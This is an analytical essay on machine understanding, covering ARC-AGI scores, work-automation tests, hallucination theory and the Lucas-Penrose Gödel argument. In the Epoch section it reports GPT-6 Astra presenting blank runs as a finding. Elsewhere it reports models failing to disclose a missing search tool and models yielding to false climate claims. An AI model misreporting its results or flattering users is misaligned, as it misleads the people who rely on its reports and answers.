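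The puzzles assume only basic ideas about objects, counting and shapes, so knowing a lot should not help much. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the organisers keep some puzzles secret.

In a June 2024 interview, Chollet said that language models mostly fetch and combine memorised patterns, and that making them larger would not enable them to adapt to something they had never seen. This claim is about functional understanding and does not depend on what a system feels. The evidence at the time supported it. GPT-3 had solved none of Chollet's ARC puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024.

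### Three tests and how long they lasted

In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 88%. Chollet accepted that it could adapt to new tasks. He suspected that it searched through many possible lines of reasoning, so he could fairly say that his criticism had been about models that answered without such a search. OpenAI had also trained o3 on some of the public puzzles.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has since released two harder tests. ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) uses the same format with more complicated rules. ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal.

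| Test | Date | System | Score | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 preview | 88% | $4,500 a puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $12 a puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | Contest winner | 24% | $0.20 a puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54% | $16 a puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $14 a puzzle |
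| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Contest winner | 91% | Not given |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | $5,200 in total |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard software | 62.7% | $26,100 in total |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's memory features | 99.9% | $18,800 in total |
| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, standard software | 81.2% | Not given |

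The December 2026 results come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. For comparison, online workers averaged about 64% on a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2, the average test-taker scored about 60%, and each puzzle was solved by at least two people.

The prediction that existing models would do badly on each new test was right for ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, although the foundation designs its tests to be hard for existing models. High scores on one version also carried over poorly to the next. GPT-5.2 Pro solved nine in ten of the first set of puzzles but only about half of the second, which had the same format. Expecting the failures to last would have been a worse forecast each time, as it took five years for a system to score roughly 85% or more on the first test, 11 months on the second and six months on the third.

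A high score is not enough to show intelligence as Chollet defines it, because the score might reflect a great deal of experience. The best contest entries of 2025 learned from hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles to reach 24%, whereas people solve the puzzles after seeing a few examples. So the results on the first two tests refute the prediction that such systems would not solve these puzzles, but they don't show that the systems learn as efficiently as people.

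Some of the puzzles can also be solved by simpler methods than one might think. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program with no neural network that solves 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at $0.000035 each, by searching for short programs that fit the examples. Anyone who thinks the puzzles require understanding has to say either that this program understands the ones it solves or that those puzzles didn't require understanding. The title suggests that Case and Danger would be fairly comfortable saying the program understands them.

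### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to measuring efficiency, because its score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation first used the second-best person on each level as the standard, but dropped this because one unlucky early choice could ruin a score. It now uses the median number of actions among people who finished the level. The change makes scores easier to earn, but it probably explains little of the rise since March, when models were failing at the games themselves. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the foundation studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%, and found recurring kinds of error.

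OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes running GPT-5.6 Sol so that the model kept its reasoning from one move to the next and the software condensed the older parts of long conversations. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The official score therefore depended partly on how much the model was allowed to remember, and not only on how well it copes with novelty.

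The foundation argues for reporting both kinds of result. Its standard software lets a model keep any notes it writes, which puts every company's model under the same conditions and is closer to what a general intelligence should be able to handle. The two results can still differ widely. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with OpenAI's memory features in December and 70.3% without them.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that before the launch, the foundation had also expected AI to remain less efficient than people, so that even a system that solved a game would need far more exploration. The foundation had tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. With its memory features on, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But it cost much more than the human testers, whom the foundation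 paid about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed.

How Astra played also bears on whether it was only recombining. Its notes recorded where objects were, how they affected each other and which moves to make in what order, in a shorthand it invented during the game. When the testers let it run code, it wrote separate programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a route finder, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. The intermediate view of understanding requires a representation of how the parts of a subject fit together, and Astra's notes and programs provided one. OpenAI could have trained Astra on similar games, but Astra still had to work out the particular rules of games that the foundation had not published.

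ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals. Its next test, due in early 2027, is meant to measure whether systems can invent new ideas.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

A system can also predict very well without finding the underlying rule. Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer on simulated solar systems to predict planets' next positions from their earlier ones, and it predicted new orbits accurately. They then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet.

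Newton's law says that this force is

F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that had been using this law to predict orbits should have needed few examples to learn the new task. Instead its forces were poor. When the researchers searched for the formula that best described them, they got a meaningless expression, and a different one for each sample of solar systems.

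The network had apparently learned to extend orbits without calculating forces. Planets follow ellipses, so one can predict a planet's path by fitting an ellipse to its past positions. Johannes Kepler did much the same before Newton was born. But Newton's law also covers tides and cannonballs, which a planet's ellipse can't be used to predict. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks trained on Othello, which tended to treat two different boards as alike if the same moves were legal on both.

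Accurate prediction by a small model trained on one kind of data is poor evidence that the model has learned a rule it can use elsewhere. A sceptic who knew only that the network predicted orbits well would have been right not to trust its predictions of forces. But the experiment does not show that transformers cannot learn the law of gravitation, because training rewarded this one only for predicting positions.

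It is still weaker evidence about large general models, which were trained on many statements of Newton's law and can write a program that applies it. Vafa and colleagues tested several such models, including o3, by giving them some examples of forces in the prompt and asking for the rest. The models' answers did not follow Newton's law either. So in mid-2025, a model could have learned a law and still fail to apply it when nobody mentioned that it was relevant. That is a real weakness, but it is different from being unable to find rules. Astra's notes on the ARC games show a later model finding and checking rules.

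### Paid work and research work

Most work is more open-ended than a puzzle with a hidden rule. The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, such as making an animated advertisement, drawing up plans for a house or building an interactive chart. People judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent of 2025 met this standard on 2.5% of the projects. Much of the failed work was incomplete or below a professional standard, and some of the files would not open.

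In November 2026 Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. It was correct to say in 2025 that agents could not yet do freelancers' jobs, and that is still true for most of these projects, but anyone who took the 2.5% score as a sign of a lasting barrier was wrong within about a year.

The research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own jobs, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. Hong, Burnham and Bye warn against reading 65% as nearly two-thirds of the way to automation, since the models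 may have met the easier requirements.

Some of the failures are odd for such capable systems. Fable 5.1 had many examples to look at when it was asked to design a graphic in Epoch's style, but it crammed in so much information that the result was hard to read. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these blanks as a key finding about what the models could do.

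*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the November test, which had a similar outcome. None of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

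The result of "none on any task" sounds worse than it is, because Epoch had removed a task from the October test that Fable 5.1 could usually do in one try. The task involved making basic charts, a step that Epoch's staff now partly automate. If testers drop the tasks that models can do, the remaining ones will always look out of reach. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, had a better impression of the same model. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges a video that Fable 5.2 made from a single loose prompt to be at the level of a human expert. But he also finds areas where it falls well behind people, and says that these gaps are harder to describe now that they no longer consist of simple errors.

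### Checkable tasks and tasks that require understanding

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe the pattern without mentioning understanding. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. They are thinking mainly of AI research. When they had agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

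A plausible explanation for this is that reinforcement learning needs a score for each of a very large number of attempts. A program can score a proof or a piece of code with little effort, but nobody can score a million research plans that easily. Being able to check answers also helps a system while it is working. ARC Prize (2025) credits much of that year's progress on its puzzles to "refinement loops", in which a system repeatedly improves its answer. In an ARC puzzle, the system can test a proposed rule on the examples. A model that rates its own chart above a better one has no comparable check to guide its revisions.

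The two explanations make different predictions when a task is new but checkable, or familiar but hard to check:

| Task | New? | Cheap to check? | Result in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | Yes | Yes, against the examples | 91% |
| ARC-AGI-3 games | Yes | Yes, the game responds | 81% or more for the best systems |
| Graphic in Epoch's style | Hardly | No | Below standard |
| Freelance projects | Partly | No | 41% for the best agent |
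| Inventing a training method | Yes | Only by costly experiments | At most 15% of the human method's gain |

If lack of understanding made systems fail at anything new, we would expect failures in the first two rows and a success in the third. Charts are common in the training data, and Epoch supplied its own examples, but the player did not know the rules of the ARC games. Whether a result can be checked correctly separates the successes from the failures. This distinction also fits the AI proofs of open mathematical problems in 2026, since a computer can check a formal proof.

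But checkability does not explain every result. The last row comes from *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which tested whether models could match a recent training technique they had never seen. Anyone can measure whether a training method works, and the models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars, but they still fell far short. A defender of Kapoor and colleagues could say that each check was too expensive to repeat often enough. But checking who won a game of Go takes almost no computation, and KataGo still kept losing to the ring attack. Language models also learned to translate and to write passable news stories by imitating vast numbers of examples, though no program can reliably grade either task. Checkability therefore seems to show where systems can improve beyond imitation, but not everything they can do.

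The line between the two kinds of task also moves. People judge the projects in the Remote Labor Index by eye, so the projects count as open-ended. The best score on the index rose by almost 39 points in 13 months, so the gap looks large but not obviously growing, at least for this kind of work.

A sceptic can still make a good case from Epoch's failed experiment. A researcher who understood what an output limit does would have seen that 22% of the answers were blank and suspected the limit. GPT-6 Astra could easily have checked this but did not. It is fair to say that it did not understand its own experiment, in the functional sense of "understand". But nobody has a way to list beforehand which tasks require this sort of understanding. Before 2024, many people would have put the ARC puzzles on the list and left simple graphics off it. By contrast, one can usually tell before running a test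 whether someone can write a program to score the answers.

A developer could use Epoch's graphics task to compare the two explanations by building an automatic grader for the style, training a model against it, and then asking for kinds of graphic the model had not practised. If designers accepted those too, the lack of an automatic check would look like the main obstacle. If the model learned only to satisfy the grader, the sceptics would have the better explanation.

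## Hallucination: does a lack of understanding explain it?

A program can check a formal proof, but a model that states someone's date of birth from memory usually has nothing to check it against and may give a fluent, confident answer that is false. Researchers call this hallucination. Many sceptics regard it as the clearest sign that language models understand nothing, and some conclude that the models will never be reliable for facts.

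### Right by accident

Bender (2024) put the argument bluntly in *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, a lecture at Harvey Mudd College. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* quotes her as saying that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance". She compared using one to asking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that answers questions with random stock replies. She also expected little from systems that look up documents before answering, since "paper mache of good data is still paper mache".

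In 2024, the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater made a more careful case, arguing that ChatGPT's output is "bullshit" as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined it. Unlike a liar, who wants to hide the truth, a bullshitter doesn't care what it is. Hicks and his colleagues say that developers design language models to produce convincing text, not to represent the world, so the models are bullshitting even when they are right. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that Frankfurt's concept does not apply to something that isn't an agent. Hicks and his colleagues had anticipated this by defining "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, not an intention to mislead.

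A model could be indifferent to truth and still be right for reasons other than chance. A thermometer has no concern for accuracy, but its readings track the temperature because the temperature causes them. Something similar could connect a model's answers to the facts. People write that Paris is the capital of France far more often than they write that Lyon is, and training favours what people write. Hicks and his co-authors accept that a bullshitter can beat chance, because true sentences will be more likely than false ones if people are more accurate than chance.

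Taken literally, Bender's comparison implies two testable predictions. If nothing connects a model's answers to the facts, better training will make the answers more fluent but will not reduce the error rate. A model's confidence will also be unrelated to whether it is right, because nothing inside it distinguishes its correct answers from its mistakes. The view that models are indifferent to truth implies neither prediction, although Hicks and his co-authors wrote that connecting a model to a search engine or database "doesn't work very well".

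### Confidence and correctness

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days they gave a 70% chance of rain. Suppose a model answers 200 questions and is 90% confident in half of its answers and 60% confident in the rest. If it is well calibrated, about 90 of the first hundred and 60 of the second will be right. If its overall accuracy is the same but its confidence is unrelated to correctness, about 75 in each group will be right. A model that got 90 and 60 right while reporting 99% and 95% confidence would be overconfident, but a user could still use its confidence to tell which answers were more likely to be right.

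Early language models did badly on such tests. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020), Jiang, Araki and colleagues asked whether three models, including GPT-2, gave well-calibrated probabilities, and answered "a relatively emphatic no". In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. For open questions, they had a model propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true, with encouraging results. They also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would know it. These predictions were generally good but poorly calibrated on new kinds of task.

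A model does not need any concern for truth to be well calibrated. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that the training loss already pushes a model towards calibration. Suppose a certain kind of question has two possible answers, and the answer a model prefers is correct 70% of the time. If the model gives that answer a probability of 0.9, its average loss is

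−(0.7 ln 0.9 + 0.3 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.76.

If the model gives a probability of 0.7, the loss is only 0.61. Training therefore lowers the model's confidence until it matches how often the model is right, at least for text like the training data. This is compatible with everything Hicks and his co-authors say about indifference.

Post-training can reduce a model's calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the base model was well calibrated but became much less so after reinforcement learning. A chatbot that sounds equally sure of everything may therefore have lost information that its base model had.

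### Why training produces false statements

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom list OpenAI as their employer, explain hallucination statistically, without mentioning understanding. They compare the task of writing only valid statements with the task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can do the sorting if we count a statement as valid when the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that had learned a subject well and never wrote anything false about it would sort statements about that subject very well. So if no one could sort statements of some kind using the training data, a model trained on those data will write false ones.

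They prove that, for a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors,

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error) − V/E − δ.

Here V is the number of valid responses to a question, E is the number of wrong ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A birthday question has 364 wrong answers and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is about 0.005. If a well-calibrated model would misclassify 10% of birthday statements, it must state a false birthday at least 19% of the time.

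Some facts are impossible to sort because they follow no pattern. To estimate how many of these a model will get wrong, Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthdays appear only once. Turing's method estimates that about 20% of further statements would be about people whose birthdays the text never gives. The model cannot work out those birthdays, but it has learned from text in which people usually state a date. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. They expect few errors about Einstein's birthday, which appears often, or about spelling, which follows patterns. Their proof assumes that the training text contains no mistakes, but real text does, so actual error rates may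 be higher.

Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. A person who fully understands what a birthday is could not work out Kalai's either, but most people would say they didn't know. A theory of hallucination has to explain why the model gave dates instead.

Part of the theory supports the sceptics. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the paper, notes that next-token training does not label statements "true" or "false". In the earlier theory that the paper extends, a "fact" is any statement that the source documents might contain. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating in that theory if it wrote something true that Wikipedia leaves out. So the mathematics does not show that models have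 any notion of truth. But it predicts errors better than the claim that "the model has no notion of truth", because it identifies which facts a model will get wrong.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that false statements survive post-training because developers optimise models for tests that give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability p of being right has an expected score of p if it guesses and zero if it abstains. Even guessing a date at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than answering "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

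They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. The expected score for guessing is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points:

| Chance of being right | Guessing, no penalty | Guessing, 3-point penalty | "I don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
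| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −2.99 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |

OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show that ordinary accuracy scores can miss a large difference in error rates. The older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini higher, although it made almost three times as many false statements.

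These figures also bear on whether models can tell when they are right. If gpt-5-thinking-mini could answer about as many questions correctly as o4-mini, but declined questions at random, it would have got only about 12% right (24% of the 48% it answered). It got almost twice that, so it must have declined mostly questions that it would have got wrong. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also declined many questions drawn from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language, the kind of rare fact on which Kalai and colleagues expect hallucinations. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, it answered "Unsure" to 55.2% and got 12.1% wrong.

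The claim that grading makes hallucination persist rests on an argument about incentives, and a convincing test would train the same model under both kinds of scoring. At least one prominent leaderboard has moved in the direction Kalai and colleagues wanted. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives factual accuracy a weight of 10% in the company's main index and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%. Under that formula, if a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 4 wrong and declines the rest, another guess raises its expected score only if the guess is at least 59% likely to be right.

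### How the rates have moved

A hallucination rate means little unless the reader knows what the model had to do and what the percentage is a share of. Recalling facts without tools is the hardest test. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (November 2025) tested models on 6,000 difficult questions in subjects such as law, health and software, and found that all but three gave more wrong answers than right ones. The company's "hallucination rate" leaves out correct answers. It is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining or answering in part. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate at the time, just over a quarter, and the rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high.

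By late 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a version without the questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46, so it got about 22% of the questions wrong and declined or partly answered the other 10%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, was therefore about 69%, worse than Claude 4.1 Opus's 48% a year earlier.

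But Claude 4.1 Opus had a net score only slightly above zero, so it got roughly a third of all the questions wrong. Fable 5.1 was more likely to guess when it lacked the answer, but it lacked the answer less often, so it made fewer false statements in total. Gemini 4 Carbon was more cautious. Its net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 gave a few more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon but far more false ones, so which model is more reliable depends on which difference matters more to the user.

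Search should help with rare facts, since the model no longer has to remember them. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that even the best models in Google's tests got about a third of the facts wrong, but that search tools improved the results. This goes against Bender's remark about paper mache. But search does not help if the web is wrong or the model misuses what it finds. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several chatbots repeated false claims circulating online, in some cases even after the charity had published a correction. A model may also fail to mention that it could not search. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models were given tasks that normally need a search, but no working search tool. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

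A model summarizing a text supplied by the user needs neither memory nor search, but it can still add things that the text does not contain. In early 2025 the company Vectara found unsupported material in 14.3% of summaries by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, compared with 3.9% for the older DeepSeek-V3. Yet R1 was better at counting letters, another task in which the prompt contains everything needed. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", V3 answered "2" or "3" over ten attempts, while R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Training a model to reason can evidently reduce one kind of false statement and increase another.

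In everyday use, error rates have mostly fallen, though not with every release. On prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations, the share of responses with at least one major error rose from 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking to 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, then fell to 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, according to OpenAI figures reported by Aigazine. In May 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal and financial prompts (The Verge, 2026). OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol in conversations where users had complained of a factual error. That test may overstate the improvement, because it uses questions that earlier models got wrong.

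### A useful warning and a failed prediction

People who warned that AI would keep producing fluent falsehoods were right. Taylor Voss of Auton AI News (2026) reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving citations invented by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier. One court imposed sanctions of more than $110,000 on lawyers for citing 15 cases that did not exist. The increase probably reflects wider use of chatbots and closer checking of court papers, since the models were improving. In September 2026, *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) described research in which major models failed to answer financial questions correctly in 57% of cases.

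The claim that correct answers are a matter of chance has held up much worse. A Magic 8 Ball would get almost none of Artificial Analysis's questions right, and it would not decline to answer the ones it was likely to get wrong. False statements also fell from about a third of the questions to about 5%, which contradicts the prediction that reliability would not improve. If Bender meant only that the models have no access to meaning, a user cannot tell from her remark how often to expect a mistake.

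Indifference to truth does seem to describe one recent failure. In a study backed by UNESCO and University College London, all 15 models tested gave accurate answers about the climate and then abandoned them when users objected, according to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026). Neither rare facts nor guessing can explain this, because the models had already given the right answer. Hicks and his co-authors could reasonably say that their account predicted this. Another possible explanation is that post-training taught the models to agree because human raters prefer agreeable answers. If so, developers could make a model stand by a correct answer by changing what they reward, whether or not the model cares about the truth.

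## Mathematical insight: the Gödel argument and the AI proofs of 2025 and 2026

Few critics who claim that a task requires understanding try to prove it, but the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose did, using Gödel's incompleteness theorem. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), Lucas argued that for every machine there is a truth of arithmetic that the machine cannot prove but a person can see is true. Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) and concluded that conscious understanding is not computation.

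### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference so precise that a program can check every step of a proof. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic can prove every truth of mathematics. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. *What Do Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?* (Wolchover, 2026) describes the result for general readers.

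Gödel showed how to write a sentence of arithmetic, G(F), that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F proved G(F), the sentence would be false. F could also prove that this proof exists, which amounts to the negation of G(F), so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore does not prove G(F), which makes G(F) true. Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency.

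### From the theorem to the mind

Lucas applied this to machines as follows:

1. A machine that works by definite rules can produce only those statements of arithmetic that some formal system F proves.
2. If F is consistent, the machine cannot produce G(F).
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G(F) is true.
4. So the machine is not an adequate model of the person's mind.

An engineer could add G(F) to the machine's axioms, but the improved machine would correspond to a new system with a Gödel sentence of its own. Programming the machine to keep adding Gödel sentences forever doesn't help, because Gödel's method also applies to the system that includes this instruction. Turing had objected that a person can beat only one machine at a time this way. Lucas replied that one at a time is enough, since anybody who thinks the mind is a machine must be able to name a machine that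 does everything the mind does.

Lucas attributed the difference to consciousness. G(F) is in effect a question about the machine's own workings. He held that a conscious being can reflect on itself without becoming something else, but a machine needs an extra part to take its own performance into account, which makes it a different machine.

### Do we know that we are consistent?

The standard objection is to the third step. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and F can prove this conditional itself. To do better than the machine, a person has to know that F is consistent. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that a system capturing all our mathematical reasoning might be as complicated as the brain. We have no reason to think we could tell that such a system was consistent by inspecting it.

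Mathematicians have been wrong about much simpler systems. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the system on which Gottlob Frege had tried to base arithmetic. An inconsistent system proves everything, including its Gödel sentence, so anyone who had "seen" that the Gödel sentence of Frege's system was true would have been mistaken.

Lucas answered that people's contradictions are slips, which they withdraw when they notice them, and that a mind may reasonably assert its own consistency on informal grounds. Careful people do try to think this way, but resolving to remove contradictions does not guarantee that none are left.

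In a reply to his critics, Penrose (1996) defended the more careful conclusion that mathematicians do not find out what is true by using an algorithm they could know to be sound, meaning that it proves only truths. Chalmers accepts this conclusion. It leaves open that our reasoning is unsound, or that it follows a sound algorithm whose soundness we can't establish. Penrose thought both were logically possible but implausible. He wrote that mathematicians make errors but can correct them against an ideal standard, and that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, most of science would collapse with it. He also couldn't see why natural selection would have given our ancestors an algorithm that can handle advanced set theory, which they had no use for. He thought it had favoured a general capacity for understanding. But that capacity might itself be an algorithm, and this argument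 gives no reason to think it isn't.

Penrose also considered machines that learn. He argued that even if nobody could understand a trained neural network, its builders would know the procedure that had produced it and could construct the corresponding formal system from that procedure. But constructing the system doesn't tell them whether it is sound. The engineers who train a language model know the training procedure in detail, and they still have to check the model's proofs.

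Chalmers thought most critics had missed the best argument in *Shadows of the Mind*. Suppose a formal system F captures all of a mathematician's reasoning. She trusts her reasoning, so on this assumption she concludes that F is sound. She also concludes that F′, which is F plus the statement "I am F", is sound, so its Gödel sentence G(F′) is true. F′ cannot prove G(F′), but she has just derived it using only her own reasoning and the assumption that she is F, so she is not F.

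Chalmers blames the contradiction in Penrose's argument on a reasoner's certainty that she is sound. Let S be the sentence "I do not believe S". If she believed S, she would be wrong. She is certain that she doesn't make such mistakes, so she concludes that she does not believe S. But that conclusion is S itself, so she now believes S and is wrong. This happens whether or not she is a machine, so the contradiction does not show that she isn't one.

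Penrose replied that the mathematician can avoid the paradox by limiting her certainty to statements of the form "this computation never stops". S has that form only if a computation generates her beliefs, so being certain of her soundness about such statements leads to a contradiction only if she is a computer. This answers the charge of paradox, but Penrose still has to assume that human mathematicians know they are sound, rather than being confident because their methods have worked so far. Most logicians and philosophers who have written about the argument reject it.

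*Provability of Consistency* (2026) objects on different grounds. It argues that ordinary formal arithmetic can verify its own consistency, if that means verifying the system's actual derivations instead of proving the one sentence Gödel used. The standard objection does not depend on whether this is right.

### One sentence or all of mathematics

If Lucas was right, each machine has at least one sentence that it cannot produce. He called the question that the machine cannot answer "a rather niggling, even trivial, question", and he granted that a machine might do better than a human mind "in nearly all respects". A machine could therefore settle every famous open problem without contradicting him.

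Penrose expected his Gödel argument to have much wider consequences. He set out to refute the premise that computational AI could lead to an intelligent robot that does mathematics. *Shadows of the Mind* contains an imaginary conversation with such a robot, and in 1996 he wrote that he did not believe a computer-controlled robot could produce such "easy-flowing intelligent-sounding dialogue". He also contended that sensitive enough questions would, in most cases, eventually expose a computer that lacked genuine understanding. Gödel's theorem implies neither claim, since hardly any conversation or mathematics depends on the Gödel sentence of one of the participants. Chatbots now talk fluently about logic, including Gödel's theorem. His claim about sensitive questions is harder to assess, because he set no limit on how long the questioning might take.

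*GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025), a paper on expert systems, draws a similar practical conclusion. It argues that the problem language models have with verification is "not one of scale but principle", because undecidability and incompleteness constrain them. Its example is asking a model whether an arbitrary program will ever stop running. Turing proved that no algorithm can answer this correctly for every program, but nobody has shown that people can do so either, and for many programs the answer is easy to find. The paper appeared in July 2025, the month language models first reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

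### Penrose's chess position

Penrose had also offered a chess position as an example of human insight. He composed it to defeat computers, and the new Penrose Institute published it in 2017. ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017) describes the position. Black is ahead by a queen, two rooks, three bishops and a pawn, but the pawns hem in every black piece except the bishops, which all move on dark squares. White can draw by moving the king around on light squares, as long as White doesn't capture a rook or push the wrong pawn. The institute said that people see this almost at once, while chess programs consistently fail to find the right move.

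The program Fritz 13 did misjudge the position, scoring Black almost 32 pawns ahead. But ChessBase's editor, Frederic Friedel, expected programs to hold the draw easily, and Penrose later agreed, saying that Fritz and Stockfish "played correctly and achieved a draw" although they did not understand the position (quoted in Futility Closet, *Black and White*, 2020). Some programs on a low skill setting avoided repeating moves, gave up their bishops and lost.

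In *Penrose Puzzle*, the chess programmer Evert explains how strong programs can manage even if they don't recognise a fortress, which is a defence that the opponent can't break down. Most moves that would ruin the fortress lose quickly, and the search detects that. Recognising fortresses would help a program only when it had to decide, earlier in the game, whether to head for one. So Fritz lacked some functional understanding of the position, but the institute was wrong about how that would affect its play. Friedel thought better tests existed, including a study he had published in 1992 in which White must give up still more material to draw. Programs playing White in that study choose the wrong plan and lose.

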